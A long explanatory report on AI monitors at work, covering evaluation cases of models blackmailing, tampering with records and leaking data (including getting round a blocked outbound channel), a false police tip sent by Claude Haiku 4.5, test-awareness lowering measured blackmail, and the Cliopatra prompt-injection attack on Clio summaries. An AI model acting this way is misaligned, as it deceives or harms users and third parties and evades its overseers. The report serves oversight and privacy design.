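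The zero applies only to those tests. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out other situations in which Claude would do harm on its own. Their results also show that a good score can mislead. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on close copies of the test scenarios, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in very different situations. Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7%. These findings are weaker evidence about later models, since Anthropic trained only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on those copies.

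Newer models can also misuse private data by being too willing to help. In one of the 2026 simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro retrieved a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member. In another, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a startup founder who was hiding a $35,000 payment to himself from investors. It tampered with the company's records for him in 13 of 20 runs. In at least one other run, it passed details from his files to a lawyer and, after he told it to stop, warned investors. An operator could not have known in advance whether the model would cover up the fraud or expose it.

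Lynch and colleagues also tested whether models would leak confidential information that seemed to show an AI company misleading the public about safety. In 260 runs across 13 models, the models tried to send the information outside the company nine times, and Claude Opus 4.7 made three of those attempts. The researchers had searched for scenarios that produce failures, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower.

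In an earlier version of that scenario, the company's systems blocked Claude Opus 4.5 from emailing outside auditors. The model then gave the evidence to a nervous junior employee and drafted a question for her to post where researchers at other companies would see it. None of the human characters had suggested this. Blocking the monitor's outbound channels is not quite enough if it can talk to staff. A monitor that could only fill in a fixed form would have had no way to persuade the employee.

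Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules for their models, a model in this position should raise its concerns or refuse to continue. OpenAI's rules forbid it to act as an enforcer of laws or morality. Whatever one thinks of whistleblowing by people, an operator has practical reasons to want the same from a monitor, because it sees only part of the context and about 25 of every 26 people it flags at the invented firm are innocent.

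### The false police tip

A model can make a false report without any motive. On the night of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to a website run by the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, and one of the pages had a form for tips.

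The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model submitted a form saying, "I may have information regarding this case." The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page about the case, but the page described no suspect. It left the optional name and contact boxes blank. Its instructions told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms.

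The website marked the tip as spam, for reasons officials didn't explain, so it never reached detectives. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and stopped the testing process responsible. It told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police called the delay "unacceptable". They had recorded the tip only as spam, so without Anthropic's notice they would probably never have known that an AI wrote it.

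Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the effect of this and similar incidents as minimal. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the company interprets the transcript as showing the model producing example content, without trying to deceive anyone. That is plausible, but the model's intent would have made no difference to a detective who followed up the tip, or to a man who happened to fit whatever description the police had.

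This model was filling in web forms and had no private records to read, so the case is weak evidence about how well a monitor would judge a suspect, but better evidence about permissions. The model's instructions listed forbidden actions but didn't include the harmful one. In another test, Anthropic told Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of a form, and it submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page. A monitor that can't submit forms can't make either mistake. After the incidents, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

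A law professor writes in PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police* that if agents carry out a million tasks a day, one error per 10,000 tasks means about 100 errors a day. A police force could probably ignore one odd tip, but it would struggle to ignore 100 a day without also ignoring some real ones.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

OpenAI made the opposite decision after its systems flagged a ChatGPT account in June 2025 for conversations about gun violence. It banned the account but didn't tell the police, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports. On 10 February 2026, the account's owner, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. The victims were her mother, her half-brother, five students and an education assistant.

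The province sued OpenAI in September. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the province alleges that the reviewers who read the conversations concluded that she posed a credible risk and recommended telling the authorities, but that the company's leadership declined. OpenAI hadn't yet responded in court when that article was published. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* reports that the company had refused to show the conversations to provincial officials. Outsiders therefore can't judge how alarming they were.

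OpenAI said the activity did not show "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", its threshold for going to the police. The company also said it tries not to report too readily because an unexpected police visit can be distressing, according to Seek Your Sounds. Altman later apologised for not alerting the police. The province's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reports.

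If the complaint is right, the monitor and the reviewers both did their jobs, and the failure came afterwards. A more accurate monitor would not have helped. A different threshold might have, and the operator can work out roughly where it should be. Let p be the chance that a flagged person is about to do serious harm, q the chance that a report would prevent it, B the harm prevented and C the harm a mistaken report does to an innocent person. Reporting does more good than harm when pqB > (1 − p)C, which means when

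p > C / (C + qB)

If an operator considers a mass shooting 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken police visit, and thinks the police could prevent one in ten, it should report anyone with more than about a 1% chance of committing one. For a leaked client list, the operator might consider the harm only ten times that of a mistaken report and put the chance of preventing it at one half, which raises the threshold to about 17%. Flags at the invented firm have only a 4% chance of being right, so the operator shouldn't report them unless an investigation raises that chance above the threshold.

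These values are invented, and people will disagree about them, but for mass violence almost any reasonable choice gives a threshold far below "imminent". OpenAI's policy therefore looks too strict for this kind of risk. But an operator should lower the threshold only so far. If every company reported everyone above 1%, about 99 in 100 reports near that line would concern people who were not going to hurt anyone, and police with thousands of such reports would investigate each one less carefully. That would reduce q and raise the threshold again.

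According to the lawsuit, one phone call could have prevented the shooting. Nobody can know that, because the police would have had eight months but might have found no grounds to act.

### Four ways to respond to a flag

When the monitor flags activity, an operator can let software block it, have its own staff review the flag, leave the review to the customer whose data it is, or report it to the authorities. Most operators will need more than one of these options, and mistakes affect different people under each.

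| Response | Who bears a false alarm | Who bears a missed or mishandled case | How the person can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic blocking | The person or business cut off, before anyone has looked | Anyone harmed after the culprit gets round the block | To someone who can lift the block quickly |
| Review by the operator | The flagged person, whose records a stranger reads | The victims, and the operator if they sue | To someone outside the review team |
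| Review by the customer | The customer's staff, and the business itself if the provider acts on the alert | The victims, who may have no connection to the customer | Staff go to their employer; the business goes to the provider |
| Report to authorities | The person the police visit, and the police, who lose time | The victims, if the police don't act | The operator can correct the report but can't undo the visit |

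*Automatic blocking* suits AI agents better than people. Anthropic reports that it has built a classifier that detects when a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm interrupts a task, which someone can restart. But if the invented firm automatically locked the account of every flagged employee, it would lock out about 100 innocent people each month to stop four wrongdoers, and all four would know that the firm suspected them.

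Blocking a single action does less damage than blocking a person. The firm could hold a suspicious outgoing email until a reviewer had looked at it. But its monitor flags 2,500 records a day, and if all of them were outgoing emails, the average employee would have one held every four days. The firm would need to hold only the highest-scoring emails and release each one automatically if nobody reviewed it within, say, an hour.

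Banning an account also doesn't stop its user from opening another. Van Rootselaar got round her ban with a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had named her, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). If a user might be violent, a ban without any follow-up may just move the conversation to an account that nobody is watching.

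*Review by the operator* adds human judgement, but when real cases are rare, most of the people accused may still be innocent. Suppose the invented firm's reviewers confirm all four real cases and wrongly confirm one in ten of the 100 false ones. They will accuse 14 people, ten of whom are innocent. Reviewers can also dismiss a real case, since someone who has just dismissed 25 flags in a row may dismiss the next one without much thought.

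The operator's interests can also influence the decision. An AI company may hesitate to report a paying customer, and an employer may welcome a reason to dismiss someone who has complained. The operator should record what each reviewer recommended and who overruled them. The dispute over Tumbler Ridge would be easier to settle if OpenAI had published such a record, with the private details removed.

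*Review by the customer* keeps the text away from the AI company, which gets little more than an alert under both companies' newest designs. The customer's staff also have context for judging a flag, such as knowing that a request for working attack code came from a team hired to test the firm's defences. This probably makes their reviews more accurate, but only if the customer is honest.

A provider can still make a decision that harms a customer without seeing the evidence. OpenAI uses the signal it receives to decide whether to take action against the customer. A customer who wants to appeal can investigate in its own systems and choose to share relevant content with OpenAI, but this means giving up some of the privacy it chose the arrangement for. A law firm might be unable to share a client's papers even if those papers would clear the firm. Only the business can appeal this way, so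 an employee whose work caused the flag depends on the employer to take up the case.

*Reporting to authorities* is sometimes a legal duty, as it is for AI companies in the US that find apparent child sexual abuse material. Tom's Hardware notes that for threats of violence, OpenAI's privacy terms let the company decide whether to share data with the authorities. British Columbia's attorney general argues that companies cannot be left to regulate themselves in this way.

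Some people would go further and let the model make the report. Anthropic found in 2025 that Claude Opus 4, when given a command line and told to take initiative, would sometimes lock users out of systems or email the press and police about apparent wrongdoing. The company warned that the model could get this wrong if users gave it incomplete or misleading information, according to BGR's *Claude 4 AI will try to report you to authorities* (2025). O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models* predicts that legislators will almost certainly insist that AI inform the police, now that people know it can.

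There is a good case for letting the model report to the police itself. If OpenAI's leadership did overrule its reviewers, an automatic report would have reached the police even though the leadership decided against one. But a law can require a company to report without letting the model do it. It could set the threshold, require a named person to report within a day of a reviewer's recommendation, and stop the leadership from blocking the report. At the invented firm, that person could also tell a real threat from an email planted to get a colleague arrested.

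### How a person can appeal

People can't appeal against a flag they don't know about. Telling them immediately would warn the four real wrongdoers along with the 100 innocent employees, so the firm has a good reason to wait. It has much less reason to stay silent once it has closed the case. If it then told each innocent employee which of their records a reviewer had opened, the staff would soon learn how often the monitor is wrong. Management may dislike that, but the staff have a reason to know because the errors harm them.

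Anyone facing a penalty needs to see the messages used as evidence, not just a score. The firm should keep the whole conversation until the appeal is over, even past its normal deletion date, because an innocent explanation may depend on the other messages.

The person who decides the appeal should not have handled the original flag and should not start from the first reviewer's conclusion. If the ten innocent people whom the firm's reviewers accused all appeal to someone who independently gets one decision in ten wrong, on average only one will still be penalized.

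European law already requires part of this. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. If a company claims an exception based on a contract or the person's explicit consent, it must still let them give their side, contest the decision and have a human review it. Automatically dismissing an employee would clearly count as a serious effect, but holding an email for an hour probably would not.

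Speed matters most when the penalty comes before the review. An employee whose account the software has locked can't work, so the firm should answer the appeal the same day and restore access by default if it misses the deadline. A mistaken report to the police is the hardest error to put right. The operator can send a correction, ask the police to attach it to their file and tell the person it reported what happened, but only if it has kept a record of every report and checks that record often. Anthropic took 72 days to find one false tip, and a police investigation can do a lot of harm in that time.

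## Keeping private details out of the monitor's reports

Some of a monitor's reports describe groups of people instead of accusing one person. An AI company may want to know what its customers use a model for, and the invented firm's managers may want a monthly summary of the problems the monitor has found. Such a summary can identify someone even if its readers never open a record. If the staff of a three-person branch office read that one of them asked how to hide a drinking problem, the other two can each narrow it down to two colleagues.

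### How Clio summarises conversations

The best-documented system for writing such summaries is Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use Claude and has since renamed Anthropic Insights. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe it, the system works in five stages:

1. A small model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other private details.
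2. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups conversations whose numbers are close together.
3. The system drops any group that has too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
5. Another model rates the privacy of each summary from 1 to 5, and the system removes those that fail. A 1 means that the text could identify a person, a 3 that it narrows the field to a few thousand people, and a 5 that it identifies nobody. The pass mark is 3.

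Analysts see each group's title, summary and size. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

### What Clio's own tests found

Tamkin and colleagues used the rating model to measure how much private information remained at different stages of a run on 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% after the first stage. None of the group summaries scored 3 or below. They also tested the rating model on 1,237 examples, about half of which contained fictional private details, and it classified 98% correctly.

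This is good evidence that a name or address seldom survives all five stages by accident, but weaker evidence that leaks are extremely rare. At 100 conversations per group, the figure used in the cost estimate, 5,000 conversations would produce only about 50 summaries, and finding no leaks in 50 is compatible with a true leak rate of almost 6%. The tests also didn't include anyone trying to get a detail out.

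The bigger limitation for anyone choosing a monitor is that these results don't apply to Clio's use as a monitor. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and it can trace results back to accounts. Only a few authorised staff can see the results. Used this way, Clio uncovered a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* limits its claim that the outputs contain no identifiable private information to Clio's use in studying broad patterns. A buyer told that a monitor is "privacy-preserving" should ask which of its uses the vendor tested.

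### Planting chats to expose someone

*Cliopatra* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that an outsider could defeat all of Clio's protections at once in a laboratory copy of the system. Suppose an attacker knows that a 47-year-old man with a cough has asked a chatbot about his health, and the attacker wants to learn the man's medical history. The attacker opens accounts and sends 49 chats that resemble the man's and contain prompt injections aimed at Clio's models.

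If the minimum group size is 50, the 49 planted chats are too few for Clio to summarise by themselves. But if the man's chat joins them, the group reaches 50 and Clio summarises it. The injected text gets the summarising model to include any medical history it finds, and the only one in the group is the man's. Because the size rule hides smaller groups, the attacker can also tell that the attack has worked when a summary appears.

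The researchers ran their own copy of Clio on real chats from WildChat, a public dataset, and added 100 synthetic medical chats as targets. They did not use Anthropic's systems or its users' data. The attacker always knew the target's age and gender, at least one symptom, and the list of diseases the target might have. In the main version of the attack, the attacker answered only when a summary seemed to match the target.

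The paper's headline result comes from a copy of Clio running on Alibaba's Qwen models, where the attack extracted information from up to 65% of medical chats and nearly all of its answers were right. On Claude models, with the same single symptom known, the attack gave answers for 17% of the targets, and all of those answers were right. A model that guessed from the age, gender and symptom alone was right for about 24% of those targets.

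| Models running Clio | Symptoms known | Real chats in the data | Targets the attack gave an answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1 | 1,000 | 65% |
| Claude | 1 | 1,000 | 17% |
| Claude | 5 | 1,000 | 26% |
| Claude | 5 | 10,000 | 8% |
| Claude | 5 | 100,000 | 2% |

Adding more chats clearly helps, because the target's chat is then more likely to end up in a different group. The last row represents only two of the 100 targets. The attack was right about both, which is weak evidence for 100% precision, though both people would still have lost privacy.

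For the first stage, the Claude set-up used Claude Haiku 3, a small model from 2024, which left the disease in 49% of its answers. A newer model might remove more, but the researchers didn't test one. Success at this stage matters a lot. In another experiment, the researchers targeted 100 chats that each asked for an app and included a secret key to an online service. The first stage dropped 44 of the keys, and the attack recovered the other 56. Each chat included an instruction to reproduce the key exactly, which may have made the key more likely to get through the first stage.

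Across four families of models, the final privacy check flagged none of the 163 summaries from which the attack extracted the disease, and it gave 57.7% of them a perfect 5. Using the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the checker made no difference. The checkers' stated reasons were that the summaries contained no names or places, that age and gender are common information, and that the symptoms were generic.

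Those ratings are defensible on Clio's own scale. In one of the examples in the checker's instructions, a summary about a user's severe suicidal thoughts gets a 5 because it names nobody. But the scale measures whether a stranger could identify the person in a summary, and this attacker already knows who the person is and lacks only one fact. Annamalai and colleagues argue that Clio's broad claim to preserve privacy should cover that case too.

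Human reviewers might not do much better. In a disguised version of the attack, the summary looked like an ordinary request for help with a paper about COVID-19 and a second disease, the one the target had. On Claude models, this version gave answers for 25% of targets, compared with 26% for the undisguised version.

### The outside audit

In August 2026, Anthropic published group summaries from three outside studies of Claude, by researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered roughly 250,000 conversations, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Before publishing, the company asked a privacy lab at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the summaries.

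Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the lab had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits and identified nobody. The lab did link one group to a popular open-source project, because the summary had kept distinctive phrases from the tool. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy breach, since it reveals nothing about an identifiable person, but plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

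The auditors worked from finished summaries, so they had no opportunity to plant chats. Anthropic considered that attack separately and called it "extremely difficult in practice". An attacker would have to plant chats without knowing the study's timing or questions. The random sample would then have to include enough of those chats to form a group, and they would have to get past both the automated checks and the staff who read every summary.

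The experiments by Annamalai and colleagues suggest that Anthropic is right about the odds of an attacker using a published study to expose any one person's chat. If users hold 250 million conversations during the study and Anthropic samples one in 1,000, the target's chat has a 0.1% chance of being picked, and the attacker would have to plant about 49,000 chats to get 49 into the sample.

An attacker who can't predict the sample can plant extra chats, but these make the summarising model less likely to read the target's chat. When the researchers put 1,000 planted chats among 100,000 real ones, the planted chats shared a group with 9% of the targets in the Claude set-up. The summarising model reads only about 50 chats from each group, so it would read the target's chat about 5% of the time in those cases. Multiplying the two gives a success rate below one in 200, before accounting for Anthropic's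 sampling. Larger minimum group sizes would push attackers to plant more chats, which would lower their chance of success.

The argument is weaker inside a company. Annamalai and colleagues describe an outsider who plants the chats and a curious employee who reads the summaries, and the audit's threat model (the attacks it covers) leaves out Anthropic's internal use of the tool. A workplace monitor also lacks the protection of random sampling because it reads every record. It applies the same questions each month, so a colleague who fails in March can try again in April. If the invented firm produced a separate report for each small department, some reports might draw on only about 1,000 messages, the size at which the attack worked best.

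The firm can make the attack harder by reporting on all 10,000 staff together and by requiring each group to include a minimum number of employees, as Clio does with accounts. Forty-nine emails from one colleague would then count only once towards the minimum. Messages from outside the firm shouldn't count, because a stranger can invent as many senders as they need.

Some experts think Clio may be safe enough in its usual setting. In *Research highlight*, the privacy consultant Damien Desfontaines criticises Clio's designers for overlooking planted data but says a mathematical guarantee may be unnecessary in practice. His reasons include the random sampling and Anthropic's not sharing the data publicly. The second reason doesn't hold for the summaries released in August.

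### Differential privacy

Counts can leak information even when nobody has planted chats. In an example from Anthropic's appendix, 70% of users in a group of 100 conversations showed low frustration and 29% showed medium. The system hides the "high" category because it is too small, but anyone can subtract to find that it contains one conversation. If the invented firm reports 12 flagged employees in a department in March and 11 in April, and only one person has left, colleagues may conclude that this person was flagged.

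Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change what a system publishes. A program M meets the limit if, for every set S of possible reports,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

The datasets D and D′ are identical except that one includes an extra record. M must use randomness, so the same data can produce different reports. The number ε limits how much more likely any report can be with the record than without it, so a smaller ε gives more privacy. The number δ is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails.

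Suppose that δ = 0 and an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that Anna's record is in the data. Those are odds of 1 to 1, and reading the report can multiply them by at most e^ε. If ε = 1, the odds rise to at most 2.72 to 1, so the observer can be at most 73% certain (2.72 ÷ 3.72). If ε = 0.1, the limit is 52.5%. If ε = 5, it is 99.3%, which gives Anna very little protection.

The guarantee holds no matter what the observer already knows. It also holds if the observer has planted chats, because those chats are in both D and D′, which still differ only in Anna's record.

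The usual way to meet the limit is to add random noise to counts. If 104 employees were flagged in a month, the firm could add a random whole number x to that count before publishing it, choosing each x with probability proportional to e^(−ε|x|). Adding or removing one employee changes the true count by at most one, which changes the probability of any published figure by a factor of at most e^ε. The published figure is off by about one on average with ε = 1, and by about ten with ε = 0.1. An error of ten hardly matters in a count of 10,000, but it makes a count of one useless.

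Each new report weakens the protection, because the ε values add up. Twelve monthly reports with ε = 1 give a total of 12, which could raise the observer's certainty about someone who was in the data all year from 50% to more than 99.999%. To keep the yearly total at 1, the firm would have to use ε = 1/12 each month and accept an average error of about 12 people.

The strength of the guarantee also depends on whether it covers a record or a person. If it covers one record with ε = 1, someone with ten records gets a weaker guarantee, ε = 10. The invented firm's employees each produce 1,500 records in 30 days, so a guarantee per record would give them very little protection.

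### Urania and the cost in quality

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of Clio with such a guarantee. Urania adds noise when it groups the conversations and when it counts the conversations in each group. A model then chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and passes only the most common keywords to the model that writes the summary. That model never receives a conversation, so prompt injection can't make it repeat one.

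The guarantee makes the summaries much less detailed. Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public set of chatbot conversations and measured how many of the topics found by a simplified, unprotected Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries. Without noise, Urania covered 91% of them. It covered 72% at the loosest privacy setting and only 8% at the strictest, while the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to about 300. For a conversation about whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the unprotected system's summary mentioned Russian language support, but Urania's mentioned AI-powered applications and open-source technology.

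AI judges nevertheless preferred Urania's summaries 62–70% of the time. But both systems scored poorly when a judge rated their summaries separately, averaging below 1.4 out of 5. Liu and colleagues suspect that the judges favored broad descriptions and that people would be more likely to notice the missing detail.

Even the strictest setting gives a weak formal guarantee. The ε values of its parts add up to 5, compared with 17 for the loosest setting. The guarantee also covers only single conversations, so it is even weaker for people who have several.

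In practice, the noise seems to give people more protection than is guaranteed. Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on a simplified Urania with ε = 25, a value that in theory allows an attacker near-certainty. On Claude models, the attacker's answers were right 48% of the time, compared with 100% against Clio. With ε = 50, they were right 65% of the time on Claude models and always right on Qwen. Peter Kairouz of Google is an author of both the attack and Urania, so an independent replication would be useful.

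Google has since applied Urania to real conversations in which people asked its Nano Banana model to create or edit images, some of which showed the users or their families (*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, 2026). Urania also serves as a baseline for newer methods with strict guarantees, such as the one in *SHIP* (2026).

### Why the method can't name an offender

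Differential privacy suits studies of how people use an image generator, because removing one user barely changes the result. It is a poor fit for a monitor that names offenders, because that result should depend almost entirely on what one person did. Desfontaines explains that looking for outliers conflicts with the method's basic goal of hiding everyone, including outliers.

At the invented firm, a flag from the monitor multiplies the odds that someone is guilty by 80. If the firm applied differential privacy to each employee's whole set of records, with ε = 1 and δ = 0, a flag could multiply those odds by at most e² ≈ 7.4, because replacing an innocent person's records with a guilty person's takes two steps, removing one set and adding the other. Odds of 1 to 2,000 would rise to at most about 1 to 270, far too low to justify opening anyone's mailbox.

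To allow a factor of 80, the firm would need ε to be at least 2.2 every month. After a year, the total would be above 26, and the guarantee would be worthless.

Researchers have proposed weaker guarantees that protect ordinary records but allow unusual ones to be revealed. These might suit a bank looking for strange transactions, but at the invented firm they would give the least protection to innocent people with unusual jobs or habits. Clio has a milder version of the same problem. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss a single case of extreme misuse because it drops small groups.

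The firm therefore needs different protection for its statistics and its flags. It can use differential privacy when it tells staff how many people the monitor flagged and how many of those flags were wrong. A flag has to identify someone, so the firm can protect it only by keeping it narrow, like OpenAI's safety signals, and restricting who receives it.

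## Checking the monitor and the people who run it

Someone at the hypothetical firm decides who receives the monitor's flags and could pass them to a friend or a blackmailer. The firm could hire an auditor to prevent this, but the auditor would also see private records, so someone would have to check the auditor. The Roman poet Juvenal raised the same problem about men who set guards over their wives.

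### Where the chain of watchers can end

The economist Leonid Hurwicz took up Juvenal's question in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). If every guard needs another guard, no finite number is enough, and enforcement looks impossible. Hurwicz thought this was too pessimistic, because many rules work fairly well in practice, and he described several ways the chain of guards could end.

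Some rules can be enforced without a human guard, for example by a device at a car-park exit that slashes the tyres of anyone who shouldn't be using it. Some guards, whom Hurwicz called intervenors, are honest and have enough power or standing to keep others honest. Voters can remove supervisors who hold elected office, and have their own reasons to want the rules enforced. Three guards can also watch each other in a circle, with the first watching the third.

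Another of Hurwicz's examples doesn't depend on anyone being honest. Members of an agency took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share further up. Higher judicial officials then set up a sting operation, which led to arrests, helped the officials' careers and protected them from blame.

The invented firm could use most of these ideas. A program that compares two numbers can replace the tyre-slashing device, and an elected works council can take the place of the voters, provided it finds out what the managers are doing. The circle is riskier, because guards who depend on each other can make deals. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, assumes that guardians have no ethical motives and watch one another in a chain, where any two neighbours can make a deal to avoid a punishment. Monitoring in such a chain is impossible if rewards and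 punishments have an upper limit.

Most workplaces have more honest people than that. But the result is a good reason to keep neighbours in the chain from making deals with each other, for example by not letting an administrator choose or know in advance which auditor will check their searches.

### Paying the monitor to look

A monitor who takes no bribes may still stop looking, especially if there is rarely anything to see. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposes a contract that gives the monitor a reason to keep looking, even when looking takes effort and nobody else can see what the monitor saw.

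In the example, Robinson monitors a worker called Friday, and checking whether Friday is working costs Robinson $1 of effort a day. If Friday always works, Robinson can skip the check, report that Friday worked and always be right. Paying Robinson only for catching Friday idle doesn't help, because Robinson could falsely report that Friday was idle.

So the owner secretly tells Friday to take a random one day in ten off, without telling Robinson which. The owner pays Robinson *a* dollars for correctly reporting work, *b* dollars for correctly reporting idleness, and nothing for a wrong report. Robinson then has three options:

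| What Robinson does | Average gain per day |
|---|---|
| Looks, and reports truthfully | 0.9a + 0.1b − 1 |
| Stays in bed and always reports work | 0.9a |
| Stays in bed and always reports idleness | 0.1b |

Looking beats the second option if 0.1b is more than $1, so b must be more than $10. It beats the third if 0.9a is more than $1, so a must be more than about $1.11. If a and b are just above these minimums, Robinson's pay averages a little over $2 a day for $1 of effort.

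If the owner plants violations, here idle days, on a share σ of days and looking costs the monitor c, the reward for correctly reporting idleness must be more than c/σ. If looking costs $1 and one day in 1,000 is a planted idle day, the reward must be more than $1,000. The owner can bring the number of violations close to zero but cannot eliminate them, which is roughly what economists call virtual enforcement.

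The contract needs several assumptions:

- Robinson cares about the money and can tell work from idleness by looking.
- Friday follows the secret instructions, which means that the owner must also penalise Friday for being idle on a working day.
- The owner keeps an honest record of the instructions and pays what the contract promises.
- Friday doesn't tell Robinson which days are planted.

The last assumption is the easiest to break. If Friday reveals the planted days in return for half of each $10 reward, Robinson can collect the full pay without ever getting up. Strulovici's result depends on this kind of deal between neighbours.

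The invented firm has a similar problem with its human reviewers, who dismiss about 25 false flags for every real one and may stop reading carefully. A bonus for catching cases the firm has planted would give them a reason to keep paying attention. A bonus would not work on the monitoring model, but the firm can use the same planted cases to measure how much the model misses, and replace it if it misses too much.

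The contract doesn't stop an owner from having the wrong things watched. In 1972, the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz raised the question in Rahman's title and suggested giving the monitor the firm's leftover profits. The monitor would then have a strong reason to catch idle workers but no particular reason to respect their privacy.

### Logs that show tampering

An auditor needs a reliable record of what the monitor and its administrators did. A tamper-evident log is a record in which anyone can detect a later change or deletion. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short string, usually of 256 bits. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same string.

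In a hash chain, each hash covers the new entry and the hash before it. Here is a chain of four entries from the invented firm:

| Entry | What happened | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ | The monitor started its daily scan | h₁ = H(e₁) |
| e₂ | An administrator searched all records for "union" | h₂ = H(h₁, e₂) |
| e₃ | A reviewer opened a flagged email | h₃ = H(h₂, e₃) |
| e₄ | An administrator changed the score needed for a flag | h₄ = H(h₃, e₄) |

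If the administrator later changes "union" to "invoice" in e₂, the entry no longer matches h₂. Correcting h₂ makes h₃ wrong, and correcting h₃ makes h₄ wrong. But a computer can recalculate all of them in far less than a second, so an administrator who controls the whole log can replace the chain with a new, consistent one.

The chain therefore protects the log only if someone outside the operator's control has a copy of h₄. If the works council's lawyer received h₄ that evening, the final value of the rewritten chain won't match the lawyer's copy. The lawyer stores only 32 bytes and learns nothing about the records, as long as the firm adds a random number to each entry. Without that number, someone could guess an entry's text and test the guess against the hash. If the firm sent the lawyer a new hash every minute, it would send about 46 kilobytes a day, and the administrator would have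 at most a minute to rewrite an entry unnoticed.

A mismatched hash shows that somebody changed the log, but it doesn't show what the original entries were. The firm should therefore also keep an encrypted copy of the full log where its administrators can't reach it.

With a hash chain, the lawyer has to work through every later entry to check an early one. A Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs:

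- The first pair gives p = H(H(e₁), H(e₂)).
- The second pair gives q = H(H(e₃), H(e₄)).
- The root is r = H(p, q), and the firm sends r to the lawyer.

To prove that e₃ is in the log, the firm provides e₃, H(e₄) and p. Anyone can hash e₃, combine the result with H(e₄) to get q, combine that with p and compare the answer with the lawyer's r. The firm has to supply two hashes for a log of four entries and only 19 for a log of 500,000. An employee could use such a proof to confirm that the firm had logged a reviewer opening her email, without seeing any of her colleagues' entries. The firm could still cheat by keeping two logs and giving different roots to different people, so the recipients should compare their roots, or the firm should publish the root.

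Neither method can reveal an action that was never logged, as happened with the FBI's unrecorded searches. The record store and the key service should therefore write the log entries themselves, because neither the monitor nor its administrators can open a record without going through them.

### Planting violations to measure the miss rate

The invented firm can count the wrongdoers its monitor catches but not the ones it misses. It can estimate the miss rate by staging violations. For example, a volunteer with written permission, which the auditor keeps sealed, could email a list of fictional clients to an outside address.

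If the monitor misses a share m of planted cases and the firm wants to know m to within d, with 95% confidence, it needs about

n = 1.96² × m(1 − m) ÷ d²

planted cases. For a monitor that misses 20%, 25 cases would give a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. The margin is about eight points with 100 cases, five with 246 and two with 1,537.

A fairly small number of test cases can rule out a high miss rate if the monitor catches them all. A monitor that misses 5% of cases would catch 59 in a row less than 5% of the time, so a perfect score on 59 is fairly good evidence that the miss rate is lower. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes a perfect score on about 300.

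If the firm planted 20 cases a month, it would reach the 246 it needs in a little over a year. At an 80% catch rate, those cases would add 16 flags a month to the roughly 104 that reviewers already handle, which seems manageable.

The firm should follow each planted case through to a decision. Suppose the monitor flags 80% of them, an automatic filter passes on 90% of those, and reviewers recognise 75% of the cases that reach them. The whole system then catches 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 54%, and a firm that published only the 80% would mislead its staff.

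These estimates are reliable only if the planted cases are realistic. Real leakers may be more careful than a volunteer, and a capable model may recognise a test and behave better during it. An outsider should write some of the cases, modelled on real incidents, and change them often. The auditor should also receive a hash of the list of cases before the test starts, so that the firm can't secretly remove the ones its monitor missed.

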